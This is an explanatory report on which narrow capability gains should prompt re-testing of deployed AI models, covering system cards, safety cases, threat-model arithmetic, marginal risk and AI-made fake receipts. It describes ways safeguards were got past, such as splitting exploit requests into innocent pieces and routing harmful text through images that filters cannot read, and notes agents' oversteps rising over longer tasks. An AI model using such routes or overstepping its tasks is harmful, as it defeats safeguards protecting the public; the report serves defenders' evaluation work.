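# Which Narrow Capability Gains Should Trigger Re-evaluation of a Deployed AI Model

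## What a release test covers and how a deployed model changes afterwards

Re-evaluating a deployed AI model means testing it again, after people outside its development team have begun to use it, to check for dangerous capabilities and whether its safeguards still work. "Deployed model" includes the software around the model, such as its standing instructions, its filters and the tools through which users reach it. Developers test their models extensively before release and then keep changing them. A model may receive further training, a web browser, more computing time, or a single new skill such as drawing legible text in an image or copying a voice. A narrow capability gain is an improvement in one skill with little change in general ability. Most such gains are probably harmless, but a few make possible a harm that the release tests had ruled out. The developer discovers this either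 by testing again or after the harm has occurred.

### What developers test before release

Leading developers release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the tests and their results. Two cards from September 2026 show current practice: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both describe many tests, but two groups of tests matter most for severe harm.

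Capability tests measure the most a model can do. For biological weapons, Anthropic asked specialists to develop attack scenarios with the model and rate how much it added to what they could find elsewhere. It also ran automated tests, including two long virology tasks that require a complete design for acquiring a pathogen. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on these tasks, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. Much of this work used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual training to refuse, because refusals hide what a model can do. Drawing out a model's full ability, so that a test does not understate it, is called elicitation.

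The other group of tests covers safeguards, which are any measures that prevent or limit harmful use, such as refusal training, output filters, account monitoring and restricted access. Testers try to get around these measures as an attacker would. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known exploits (code that turns a software flaw into a break-in). It got no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions it reached one by splitting the job into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps.

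### The two arguments behind a release decision

A decision to release a model usually rests on one of two arguments: the model cannot do the harmful thing, or it can but the safeguards hold. Anthropic used both when it assessed whether Mythos 5.1 could help people develop or use chemical and biological weapons. It used the first argument for a threshold called CB-2, which a model crosses if it can stand in for the rare specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons of these kinds. The company concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. A model crosses a lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them. The company could not say with confidence that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-1, so it treated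 the threshold as crossed and relied on real-time filters, access controls, a bounty for reported weaknesses and protection against theft of the model. It rates the remaining risk as low but not negligible.

OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra. The model is below the company's "High" threshold in AI self-improvement, but it counts as High in biology and chemistry and reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity, so OpenAI had to show that its safeguards suffice in those areas.

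The literature on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) makes finer distinctions. *Safety Cases* (2024) illustrates four types of argument with a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he would not steal even though he could (trustworthiness), or because a credible adviser vouches for him (deference). In a developer's release decision, "the safeguards hold" mostly means control, with some trustworthiness, since refusal training tries to change the model's inclinations as well as constrain it.

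The easier way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it lacks dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on this argument and that developers would need others once models crossed dangerous thresholds. This has happened in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert opinion, it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities, a level its earlier models had not reached. It released Astra the following month, justifying the decision with its safeguards.

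Either argument holds only for what the developer tested. Three things in particular can move.

A test result applies to one version of a model, defined by its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. More training changes the weights and so produces a new version. Anthropic tests several snapshots during training and states which snapshot each result comes from.

A real inability finding shows only that the model failed with the tools, time and prompting that the testers gave it, whereas the infant in the analogy cannot steal the diamond whatever the room looks like. OpenAI accordingly describes its capability results as a "lower bound". An affordance, meaning something a model can reach or has permission to do, such as browsing the web or running programs, can turn failure into success. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026)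 similarly argues that a certificate for one configuration may lose its validity as models, tools or code change, unless the deployed system restricts and records those changes.

What people can do with a model depends on its filters as well as its weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos, with some filters relaxed, only to vetted people and organisations. When Fable's filters flag a cybersecurity request, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The filters consistently flagged requests in Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company judged Fable 5.1 no more dangerous than Opus 4.8 in this field and published no separate cyber capability scores for it. With safeguards off, the same weights produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser. Filters keep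 ordinary users from that ability, but filters can change. Those on Fable 5.1 let every user search source code for vulnerabilities, and they block such work less often than Fable 5's did.

### Three layers of change

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort the changes that follow a release into three layers. The title refers to changes that affect a deployed model's behaviour without public disclosure.

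At the model layer, the weights change through further training or compression. One common form of compression, quantization, stores the weights with less numerical precision to make the model cheaper to run. For example, programmers have called the Chinese developer DeepSeek's model by the same name, "deepseek-chat", since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall count ten documented releases under that name over nineteen months. An application built on it in the first month was running on a different model by the end, with no change to the application's own code.

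The system layer is everything the provider wraps around the weights. It includes:

- the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message;
- filters that screen requests and answers;
- retrieval, which looks up documents for the model to read;
- tools;
- routing, which decides which model handles a request;
- inference compute, the computation spent when a model is used, as opposed to when it is trained.

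Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. A safety test run on Azure therefore covers a different system from the one OpenAI's direct customers use.

Changes at this layer can be much larger. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card for "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and work across email, text messages and Slack. The agents used Astra's weights with a new scaffold (software that lets a model plan, call tools and work through many steps) and a new setting for how long the agent keeps working. OpenAI compared its filters in the new scaffold with those in its existing coding product and found similar block rates, at 92% in both for exploit development and attack simulation, and 87.5% against 85% for high-risk cyber activity.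 New tests of behaviour showed an effect that the earlier tests could not have detected. When the number of tasks between an agent's first and last task rose from five to ten, the share of runs with a flagged overstep rose from 8.6% to 19.7%, though none was severe.

For dangerous capabilities, the appendix reports no new results and relies on the findings for Astra. This matters little in cybersecurity, because Astra was already at the top level. It is a bigger assumption in biology, because there is a level above the one Astra reached and a better scaffold can improve a model's performance.

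The surface layer is where a user interacts with the model, usually a chat application or a programming interface. Anthropic tested the model's responses to harmful requests both through the programming interface without a system prompt and on its chat site, claude.ai, with one. The model handled these requests better on the chat site, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. Someone who read only the chat results would overrate the safety of a third-party application built on the programming interface without such instructions.

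Policy has concentrated on model weights. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this focus is increasingly inadequate as more improvement comes from inference compute, scaffolds and tools, and assets that the developer never had, such as classified data. Their example of a scaffold is Big Sleep, a Google system that gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown software vulnerability. They do not claim that the weights have stopped mattering, and they point out that most products built on leading models add nothing significant to what those models can do. If most changes to the system around a model are inconsequential, a rule that requires a complete review after every one would waste most of the effort spent on reviews.

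### Gains, changed behaviour and old abilities found late

A release test can go out of date in three ways, and they call for different responses.

A capability gain means the deployed model can do something it could not do before, whether because of new weights or a new tool. The first safety argument this could undermine is the inability argument, the argument that the model is safe because it is not capable of causing serious harm.

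A change in behaviour alters what the model tends to do, such as how often it refuses, without changing what it is able to do. Such changes matter for the safeguards. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's recent models, but this does not show whether it knows more.

A change in how often a model refuses can look like a change in capability when only test scores are compared. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Astra scored 63%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, which it does to avoid understating ability. The expert baseline is 80%, so whether Astra beats it depends on how refusals are counted. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the biology tests, and OpenAI attributes most of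 the very large jumps in its reported scores to safety training. Anyone who re-tests a model after an update needs both scores, or a version of the model that does not refuse, to tell whether a higher score reflects a gain in capability.

In the third case, the product stays the same, but someone finds a better way to use it and uncovers an ability the model already had. Goemans and colleagues cite a new technique for using inference compute that brought a small open model, Qwen3-4B, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also note that a model's performance depends heavily on the scaffold and that the developer may not find the best one before release. Test design adds to the uncertainty. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that the benefit of extra computation varies between benchmarks and depends on choices in the test procedure.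 The choices it examines include whether the model may submit more than once and whether it uses a fixed compute budget for one long attempt or several short ones.

If a developer re-tests a model only when a logged change looks serious, an ability the model already had at release won't trigger a re-test, because the log has no entry for it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) anticipated this problem in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They recommended that developers repeat their risk assessments whenever significant information about a model's capabilities emerges after release, and they named new enhancement techniques as one reason a model's assessed risk may change.

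### When to test again

A trigger is a condition fixed in advance that requires a re-evaluation when met. It might be a new tool, a set rise in a benchmark score, or the passing of six months. Fixing it in advance matters because a company about to ship a popular feature has a strong incentive to judge the change minor.

A trigger can lead to a light evaluation instead of a full assessment. A light evaluation is a quick, mostly automated test that shows whether more is needed. A full assessment is a complete review of risks, capabilities and safeguards that ends in a decision on whether the risk is acceptable. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the EU's code of practice for the most capable models similarly calls for lighter-touch evaluations at suitable trigger points and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. A developer's safety framework on the website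 of METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, also sets trigger points for both kinds during development and deployment.

The distinction exists because full assessments take a lot of time and labor. In one exercise in Anthropic's biology testing, five PhD biologists, each with a dedicated AI specialist, worked for 16 hours, and independent experts then graded their work. The company says it may skip such studies for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its conclusions. No one can test every combination of components either, because ten components with two settings each make 1,024 configurations.

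A developer must decide which gains justify testing again and what to monitor in order to catch them. It could track specific skills, general capability, or what the model is connected to, or it could review the model on a fixed schedule. Each option has an obvious gap. A list of skills misses whatever is not on it, and a general score may hardly move when one skill improves a great deal. A review every six months can come five months after the model gains access to a dangerous tool. Tracking connections misses an existing ability that outsiders discover in an unchanged product. How much any of these gaps matters depends on whether the gain removes a bottleneck, the step at which an attempt to cause harm would otherwise most likely have failed.

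## Working out whether a small gain opens a route to harm

To find the bottleneck, an analyst first has to write down the route to harm, which is the sequence of steps by which someone, or the model itself, could cause a particular harm. Security specialists call this a threat model. Most leading developers already have some, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes them as the "plausible pathways" to catastrophe that inform companies' capability thresholds. A pathway described only in words doesn't show how much a particular gain matters, so *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs the mapping of causes with estimates of how likely and how severe each pathway is.

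### Multiplying the steps

Give each step a chance of success, p₁ to pₙ. If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chances at another, the chance of completing the whole route is their product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Raising one step from p to p′ while the others stay the same multiplies P by p′/p.

In an invented example, a fraudster wants an insurer to pay out on a forged repair invoice. The fraudster has to find an insurer that accepts photographed documents (0.9), collect realistic details of a repair business (0.9), write plausible wording and figures (0.8), produce an image in which all the text is legible (0.05) and get the image past the insurer's check (0.7). Multiplying these probabilities gives the fraud about a 2.3% chance of success. The table shows how three different gains would change that chance.

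| Change to the deployed model | Chance that the fraud succeeds | Multiple of the original | Average of the five chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 1 | 0.67 |
| Wording improves from 0.8 to 0.95 | 2.7% | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Legible text improves from 0.05 to 0.2 | 9.1% | 4 | 0.70 |
| Legible text improves from 0.05 to 0.8 | 36% | 16 | 0.82 |

Better wording and a modest improvement in legible text each add 0.15 to the score for one step, so they raise the average score equally. But better wording raises the fraudster's chances by less than a fifth, while the modest improvement in legible text quadruples them. The large improvement in legible text raises the chances sixteenfold, although the average rises only from 0.67 to 0.82.

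The product also limits how much improving any one step can matter. Because no step's chance of success can exceed 1, improving a step with chance p can raise the overall chance by a factor of at most 1/p, which is 20 for legible text and 1.25 for wording. If a model performed the other four steps perfectly but its legible text did not improve, the fraud would still have only a 5% chance of success.

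Real tests show a similar gap between average progress and completed attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) collects results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, got through 16 steps on average and never finished in ten runs. Two models from April averaged 22 steps. GPT-5.5 finished two runs of ten, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished six. The change that matters to a defender is the move from no completed attacks to some, although the exact rates are uncertain with so few runs (two out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%).

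A small gain can matter on a long route even if no single step is weak. If all 32 steps had the same independent chance of success, raising it from 95% to 98% would increase the chance of finishing from 19% to 52%. An analyst who looks only for a bottleneck would miss this, so for long routes it is worth also calculating the effect of a slight improvement at every step.

### Where the multiplication misleads

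As Anterola and colleagues point out, the product is exact if each chance already assumes success at every earlier step, so the steps need not be independent. But when they are not independent, an analyst can get the wrong answer by multiplying scores from separate tests, or by changing one number and leaving the rest alone.

Multiplying separate scores for each step underestimates how many attackers complete a route, because the same people tend to succeed at several steps. For example, half the attackers on a two-step route might be skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the others succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is then 50%, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%, but 41% of attackers complete the route on average. The error grows with the number of steps that depend on the same skill.

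Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, deal with part of this problem by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. They also tie the estimates to the model's benchmark scores, which accounts for some of the skill that steps share. They acknowledge that their method still doesn't account for an intruder reusing one way to move between machines, or for partial success, such as stealing only some of the files, because it treats every step as a success or a failure.

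Changing only one number is risky because a gain can affect other steps. A cleaner invoice might also get past the insurer more often. If that chance rose from 0.7 to 0.85, the fraud would succeed 44% of the time instead of 36%. The insurer might instead notice the forgeries and tighten its check. If only one forged invoice in five then got through, the fraud would succeed 10% of the time, still more than four times the original rate.

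The 0.05 can also mislead if it is the chance that a single generated image is legible, because a fraudster can generate twenty images and keep the best one. If the images fail independently, the chance that at least one is legible is 64%, so legible text was never much of a bottleneck. The number for a step should therefore be the chance that an attacker succeeds after everything they would reasonably try, including retrying and picking the best output by eye. A test that scores one output per request will often understate that chance.

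### When attempts become cheaper

A gain can increase expected harm without changing the success rate. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. If the forged invoice still works only 2.3% of the time but the cost of an attempt falls from $50 to $5, a fraudster with $10,000 can make 2,000 attempts instead of 200 and expect about 46 successes instead of 4 or 5.

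When a single success would be a disaster, the risk depends on the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts. That chance is 1 − (1 − P)ᴺ, where P is the chance of success per attempt. If P is 2.3%, it is about 20% for ten attempts and 90% for a hundred.

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) built seven typical attack sequences from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They look for the stages that demand the most time, effort and knowledge, and argue that the main danger of advanced AI in this field is a sharp fall in those demands. When they tested an early Gemini 2.0 model, it solved 11 of 50 security challenges, and they concluded that AI mainly made attackers faster and let them work at larger scale. That model is long out of date, so the result is weak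 evidence about current ones. Their proposed measurements are still useful, because a test that records only whether the model succeeded would miss a tenfold fall in the time or effort an attack takes. Besides the success rate, they propose recording how long the model takes compared with a human, how much expertise the user needs and whether the model can repeat the task against many targets.

Murray and colleagues distinguish "efficacy uplift", a higher chance of success per attack, from "volume uplift", a larger number of attacks. Across their nine cyberattack scenarios, neither consistently accounted for most of the added risk. The number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed, in proportions that varied by scenario.

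### What published threat models offer

An analyst in cybersecurity can start from the nine scenarios in Murray and colleagues' study, which range from amateur phishing to espionage by a major state. Each uses steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. Murray and colleagues left out any tactic whose failure would not stop the attack. To save effort, they also did not ask experts to re-estimate any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. This is sensible because, given the upper limit of 1/p, improving such a step could raise the overall chance of success by at most 18% of its current value.

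The numbers are less reliable than the structure. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one ransomware scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human reviewed the results. Where the researchers could compare the two groups, the human experts expected much larger increases in total risk. The simulated experts often described narrow bottlenecks, such as the need for sophisticated exploits in attacks on large infrastructure, and said that passing them would greatly increase what attackers could do. This is plausible, but text from a language model is weak evidence for it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

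Detailed estimates also take weeks or months to produce. A single ransomware scenario required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds. In biology, there may not be enough data for such estimates. Anterola and colleagues applied the same general method there and found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) takes a less numerical approach. It describes each threat by where people use the model, the source of the threat and the capability that makes it possible. The analyst can't multiply these together, but must consider what the model is connected to and who can reach it.

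Deciding whether to re-test a model requires much less precision than forecasting losses. Whether the chance of producing legible text is 3% or 8% makes little difference, because it is the step to watch either way. A developer can usually decide using a list of routes to harm, a rough chance of success at each step, and a note of which steps people find slow or expensive.

### The objection that attackers could already buy the missing step

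Someone who can't produce a legible invoice with a particular model can use a photo editor, hire a forger or switch to another model. The 5% odds apply only to a fraudster who insists on using one tool for everything. On this view, the risk that matters is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this principle to models whose weights anyone can download. It treats the added risk as minimal if a capability is already cheap and accessible elsewhere.

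In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) ask analysts to identify the threat, the existing risk and defences, the evidence that the model adds risk, how easily defenders could respond, and the assumptions behind the answer. They applied this framework to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Their objection was that showing a model can help with something harmful does not show that it makes the harm more likely, not that the studies were wrong.

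Suppose that, in the invented example, a substitute already produces a legible invoice with a probability of 0.6. The fraud then succeeds 27% of the time before the model improves and 36% afterwards, so the gain raises the success rate by a third rather than sixteenfold. If the substitute were as good as the improved model, and as cheap and easy to use, the gain would add nothing, and re-testing for it would waste the developer's effort.

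Even then, an increase of a third may not be small. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A rise in the success rate from 27% to 36% means about 90 more successful frauds per thousand attempts.

The objection fails when a substitute exists but the people who might cause the harm can't or won't use it. If a forger charges $200 per invoice and the typical payout is $150, nobody hires the forger, and the relevant starting chance is still 0.05. A forger who can make ten invoices a day is also no substitute for a model that makes thousands. Photo-editing software may give a practised user a chance of 0.6 but leave everyone else close to zero.

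Kapoor and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about two harms partly for this reason. People had long used Photoshop to make fake sexual images of others without their consent, but image models that anyone could download and adapt made this much easier for non-experts, and the researchers judged the marginal risk considerable. In early 2024, they judged it low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use AI as well. Anterola and colleagues cite a more recent system of AI agents that found 203 confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. The defenders' advantage may still hold, but a finding of low marginal risk needs a date and a later check.

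A competitor's model is especially difficult to treat as a substitute. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for the argument that a substitute limits the added risk to work for deliberate misuse: attackers know about the other model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing by using both. The last condition is the least likely to hold. In the invoice example, a fraudster who can try both a substitute at 0.6 and the improved model at 0.8 has a 92% chance of getting a legible image, if the two fail independently. The gain then increases the fraudster's chance by about half, instead of a third. For accidents, the argument fails. A person who follows dangerous health advice from a chatbot did not seek it out, so every additional user of a model with that flaw adds risk.

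Measuring each new model against the latest ones can also hide how much risk accumulates. Ten successive releases that each raised the chance of producing legible text by a third would take it from 5% to almost 90%, yet each developer could truthfully call its own contribution modest. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of this pattern and finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends first setting a level of tolerable risk, so that small additions count against a limit. For models with downloadable weights, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that nobody can effectively withdraw an earlier release, so its risk stays in the baseline permanently.

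A developer can calculate the added risk against two baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without language models, which shows how much these models as a whole have changed the risk. Comparing with the best substitute available today shows how much this particular gain adds. If that second figure is small, the developer can reasonably give a re-test lower priority, provided it has evidence of the substitute's price, capacity and the skill it demands.

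### Three questions to ask of any gain

The arithmetic and the two arguments behind release decisions suggest three questions. They are a synthesis of the ideas above and not an established test:

1. Does the gain lift a bottleneck?
2. Does it carry content or actions beyond what a safeguard inspects?
3. Does it remove a reason the release decision relied on?

A yes to any of them is a reason to test again.

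To answer the question about bottlenecks, the analyst checks the known routes to harm for steps where the new skill would help. The steps that matter most are those that are likely to fail, or take a lot of time or money, even with the best substitute that likely attackers would use. In the invented example, legible text in images helps with such a step, while slightly better wording does not, although a user might notice the better wording sooner.

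The question about safeguards covers cases where the model gets no better at any step of the crime. A filter adds a step to the route because the attacker has to get past it. Suppose a filter stops 95% of requests for forged invoices by reading what users type, and the developer then lets users submit photographed handwriting that the filter can't read. The chance of getting past the filter rises from 5% to nearly 100%, and the fraud becomes up to twenty times as likely to succeed. A filter that reads an agent's messages may likewise miss what a program does after the agent starts it.

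Threat models of attackers' skills can miss the effect of a failed safeguard. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, so their estimates don't change when a filter fails. Anterola and colleagues, by contrast, include a multiplier for how openly a developer releases a model. On their central assumptions, keeping the added cyber harm from a model like Mythos Preview below $1 billion a year would require cutting attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what an unrestricted public service gives them. They stress that the figure is illustrative, but it shows how heavily a release can depend on safeguards and how much a new way around them could matter. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that many companies' safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and pay less systematic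 attention to affordances and the setting in which people use the models.

Reviewers can answer the question about the release decision using only the developer's list of reasons for releasing the model, without a threat model. For instance, Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare weapons specialists rested partly on the model's poor strategic judgement and its subtle mistakes. An update that improved its judgement would undermine part of the basis for that conclusion, even if no one had worked out which step on a route to harm it affected. A new tool that checked the model's work for mistakes might do the same.

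The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* tells developers to re-test the affected components after a material change, including a change in tool use, instead of relying on the earlier assessment.

This check works only if the original reasons are specific. A later reviewer can test a reason such as "The model makes errors in laboratory planning that a novice would not notice," but no single gain would clearly contradict one as general as "The model is not capable enough to cause serious harm."

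## What to re-test when a model can write legible text in images or copy a voice

A receipt is evidence of a purchase, and a familiar voice on the phone is evidence of who is calling, but only while they are hard to fake. Once a deployed model can write legible text in images or copy a voice, a check that other people rely on can stop working within days.

### Why image generators used to garble text

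The image generators of 2022 could produce a convincing shopfront with a sign full of shapes that only resembled letters. This was partly because of how they received the prompt. Language software usually splits text into chunks, often whole words, and gives each chunk a number. A model that receives "receipt" as a single number has no direct information about which letters the word contains. Liu, Garrette and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* by training some image generators with access to individual characters and others without it. Those with access rendered text better, and they beat competing models by more than 30 percentage points on rare words.

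The way these models built a picture probably also contributed to their errors in text. A diffusion model, the usual type at the time, starts with random noise and refines the whole image over many steps. A small error that nobody would notice in foliage can make text wrong, as when a misplaced stroke turns a 3 into an 8.

OpenAI's DALL·E models used diffusion. For GPT-4o, the company built image generation into the language model itself, which produces a picture piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before, much as it writes a sentence. In *Introducing 4o image generation*, OpenAI credits training on images and text together, followed by heavy further training. Outsiders can't easily tell which change mattered most. The new generator could use what the language model had already learned, including how to spell and what a restaurant bill looks like.

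### Fake receipts after the GPT-4o upgrade

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and added the new image generation on 25 March 2025 without changing the model's name.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) names three sources of new risk: turning one image into another, photorealism, and following detailed instructions, including rendering text. To test for these risks, OpenAI converted thousands of conversations with outside testers into an automated test, generated thousands more with software, and added prompts that resembled ordinary use. With every safeguard on, the system avoided output that broke OpenAI's policies in 97.1% of the first set, 97.5% of the second and 93.2% of the third.

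OpenAI reported separate results for sexual content, for violence and hate, and for instructions for illicit activities. It also described its work on child safety, public figures, living artists' styles and bias. It had no separate category for forged documents. The closest category, illicit instructions, covered advice on weapons, violence and crimes such as theft, and only 25 of its prompts came from human testers. In a footnote, OpenAI added that the launch had not triggered new evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its tests for severe harm. Such frameworks are written for harms much more severe than receipt fraud.

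By the end of the month, people were making fake restaurant receipts. According to *ChatGPT's new image generator is really good at faking receipts*, the investor Deedy Das posted a fake one for a real San Francisco steakhouse, and others produced similar images, including one with food or drink stains. An OpenAI spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that the company's images carry metadata showing their origin and that it acts against users who break its rules. The spokesperson also defended letting the model draw receipts, because people might use them to teach financial literacy, for example.

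That defence shows a limit of the release tests, which measured how often the system broke OpenAI's policies. If the policies allow a fake receipt, a perfect forgery passes. Repeating these tests would not have revealed the problem. Someone had to ask what a stranger could do with a legible receipt, which is the question about bottlenecks from the previous section.

The metadata attached to the image file was a weak safeguard against fake receipts. A user can remove it by taking a screenshot or a photograph of the picture, according to a report quoted in *Faking Receipts with AI* (Schneier, 2025). Detection software therefore also looks at context, such as repeated server names and times, or whether a receipt fits the employee's trip.

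In April 2025 the Polish investor Borys Musielak published a replica of his own passport that he said he had made with GPT-4o in five minutes. Such an image is enough only for checks that rely on a picture of the document. Many online checks also read the document's chip or ask for live video, and an image generator supplies neither. Entrust's *Identity in the Age of Deepfakes* (2025) argues that GPT-4o's images will not end online identity verification and predicts that they will change how companies build fraud detection. Entrust sells identity checks and has an interest in that conclusion, but the distinction between weak and strong checks is sound.

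### How much of the fraud came from the upgrade

The most useful numbers come from AppZen, whose software checks expense claims for employers. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025) cites AppZen's finding that AI-made receipts were about 14% of the fraudulent documents submitted in September 2025, compared with none in 2024. Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* reports that by mid-May 2026, AI tools had produced 70.8% of the fake receipts AppZen detected, up from none in March 2025.

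The timing suggests that the image upgrade, more than GPT-4o's original launch, led to the rise in AI-made receipts. ICAEW's article links the rise to the model's launch "last year", but AppZen was still finding no such receipts ten months after that launch. A developer that re-tested only when it released a newly named model would have missed the upgrade. Some of the receipts may also have come from Google's new image models, which Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* mentions as well.

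A rising AI share of fake receipts does not show that fraud rose. Before 2025, people faked receipts from templates. If enough of those people switched to AI, the share would reach 70.8% with no additional fraud. If the number of template fakes stayed the same and AI fakes were added to them, the total would be 1/(1 − 0.708), or about 3.4 times its old level. AppZen's percentages are consistent with both cases. They also cover only the fakes that its software caught, and the mix of those changes as detection improves. The headline of PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* is broader than the figure supports, because much expense fraud involves no fake receipt. For example, an employee can claim for a private dinner with the genuine bill. AppZen's co-founder told Treasury News Network that fakes remain "an extremely small percentage" of all receipts.

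Surveys do not settle the matter. The University of Technology Sydney's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) cites a 2024 survey, from before the upgrade existed, in which 24% of employees admitted to some form of expense fraud. Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026), based on a survey of 2,000 workers in the US and UK, reports that 40% of American employees had used AI to make a fake expense receipt. It would be surprising if more people had committed one new form of expense fraud than had recently admitted to any form of it. Different samples and wording may explain the gap, and Emburse sells expense-management software.

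The upgrade clearly made convincing fakes easier and cheaper to produce. They used to require photo-editing skill or a paid online service, as PYMNTS notes, and now a free tool produces one in under a minute. This saved some time for people who already had the skill, but it probably had a larger effect on people who would never have opened Photoshop to fake a receipt for a $40 lunch. A re-test should therefore record how much effort an unskilled person needs to make a convincing fake.

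### What changed with the image models of 2026

OpenAI has since released several better image models, including ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, which draws dense text and has a "thinking" mode that can search the web and reason before drawing. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI prompted the model for images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert reviewed the images and judged a few accurate enough to be potentially helpful, so OpenAI applied the safeguards it uses for models with High capability in biology, including a version of its biological safety policy written for images.

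The words in such an infographic may be no more dangerous than a chat model's written answer, but a filter built for typed text does not check text inside an image. The ability to write legible text in images had therefore opened a way around a safeguard against biological weapons, though it had looked like a problem of expense fraud.

OpenAI's reasoning about cyberattacks also changed within a few months. In April the company argued that image models posed no meaningful risk because they cannot create and run code in a way that would let attacks scale. It then tested its next model, released in September. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes how OpenAI adapted its written biology and cybersecurity tests. The model had to draw an image containing its working and a final answer, and graders marked the answer. Neither version of the model reached the High level in either field. Any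 developer whose model can draw text could use this method, since it reuses existing tests.

The April results also show why filters need testing separately from the model. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images and had an automated grader decide which images broke its policies. It then measured how many of those images a prompt filter and an image filter would have caught.

| Images 2.0 under adversarial prompts | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
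|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Of these, caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by either | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Share of all images that broke policy and got through | 0.9% | 0.8% |

In thinking mode the filters missed one forbidden image in eight, compared with one in 25 in standard mode. The overall rate in the bottom row still held steady, because in thinking mode the model turned more of the harmful requests into harmless pictures. If someone found a way to stop it doing that, the filters would catch a smaller share of forbidden images than in standard mode. The comparison is not exact, because the forbidden images the model still produces in thinking mode may be the ones that are hard to detect. It still gives a reason to report each layer's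 results as well as the total.

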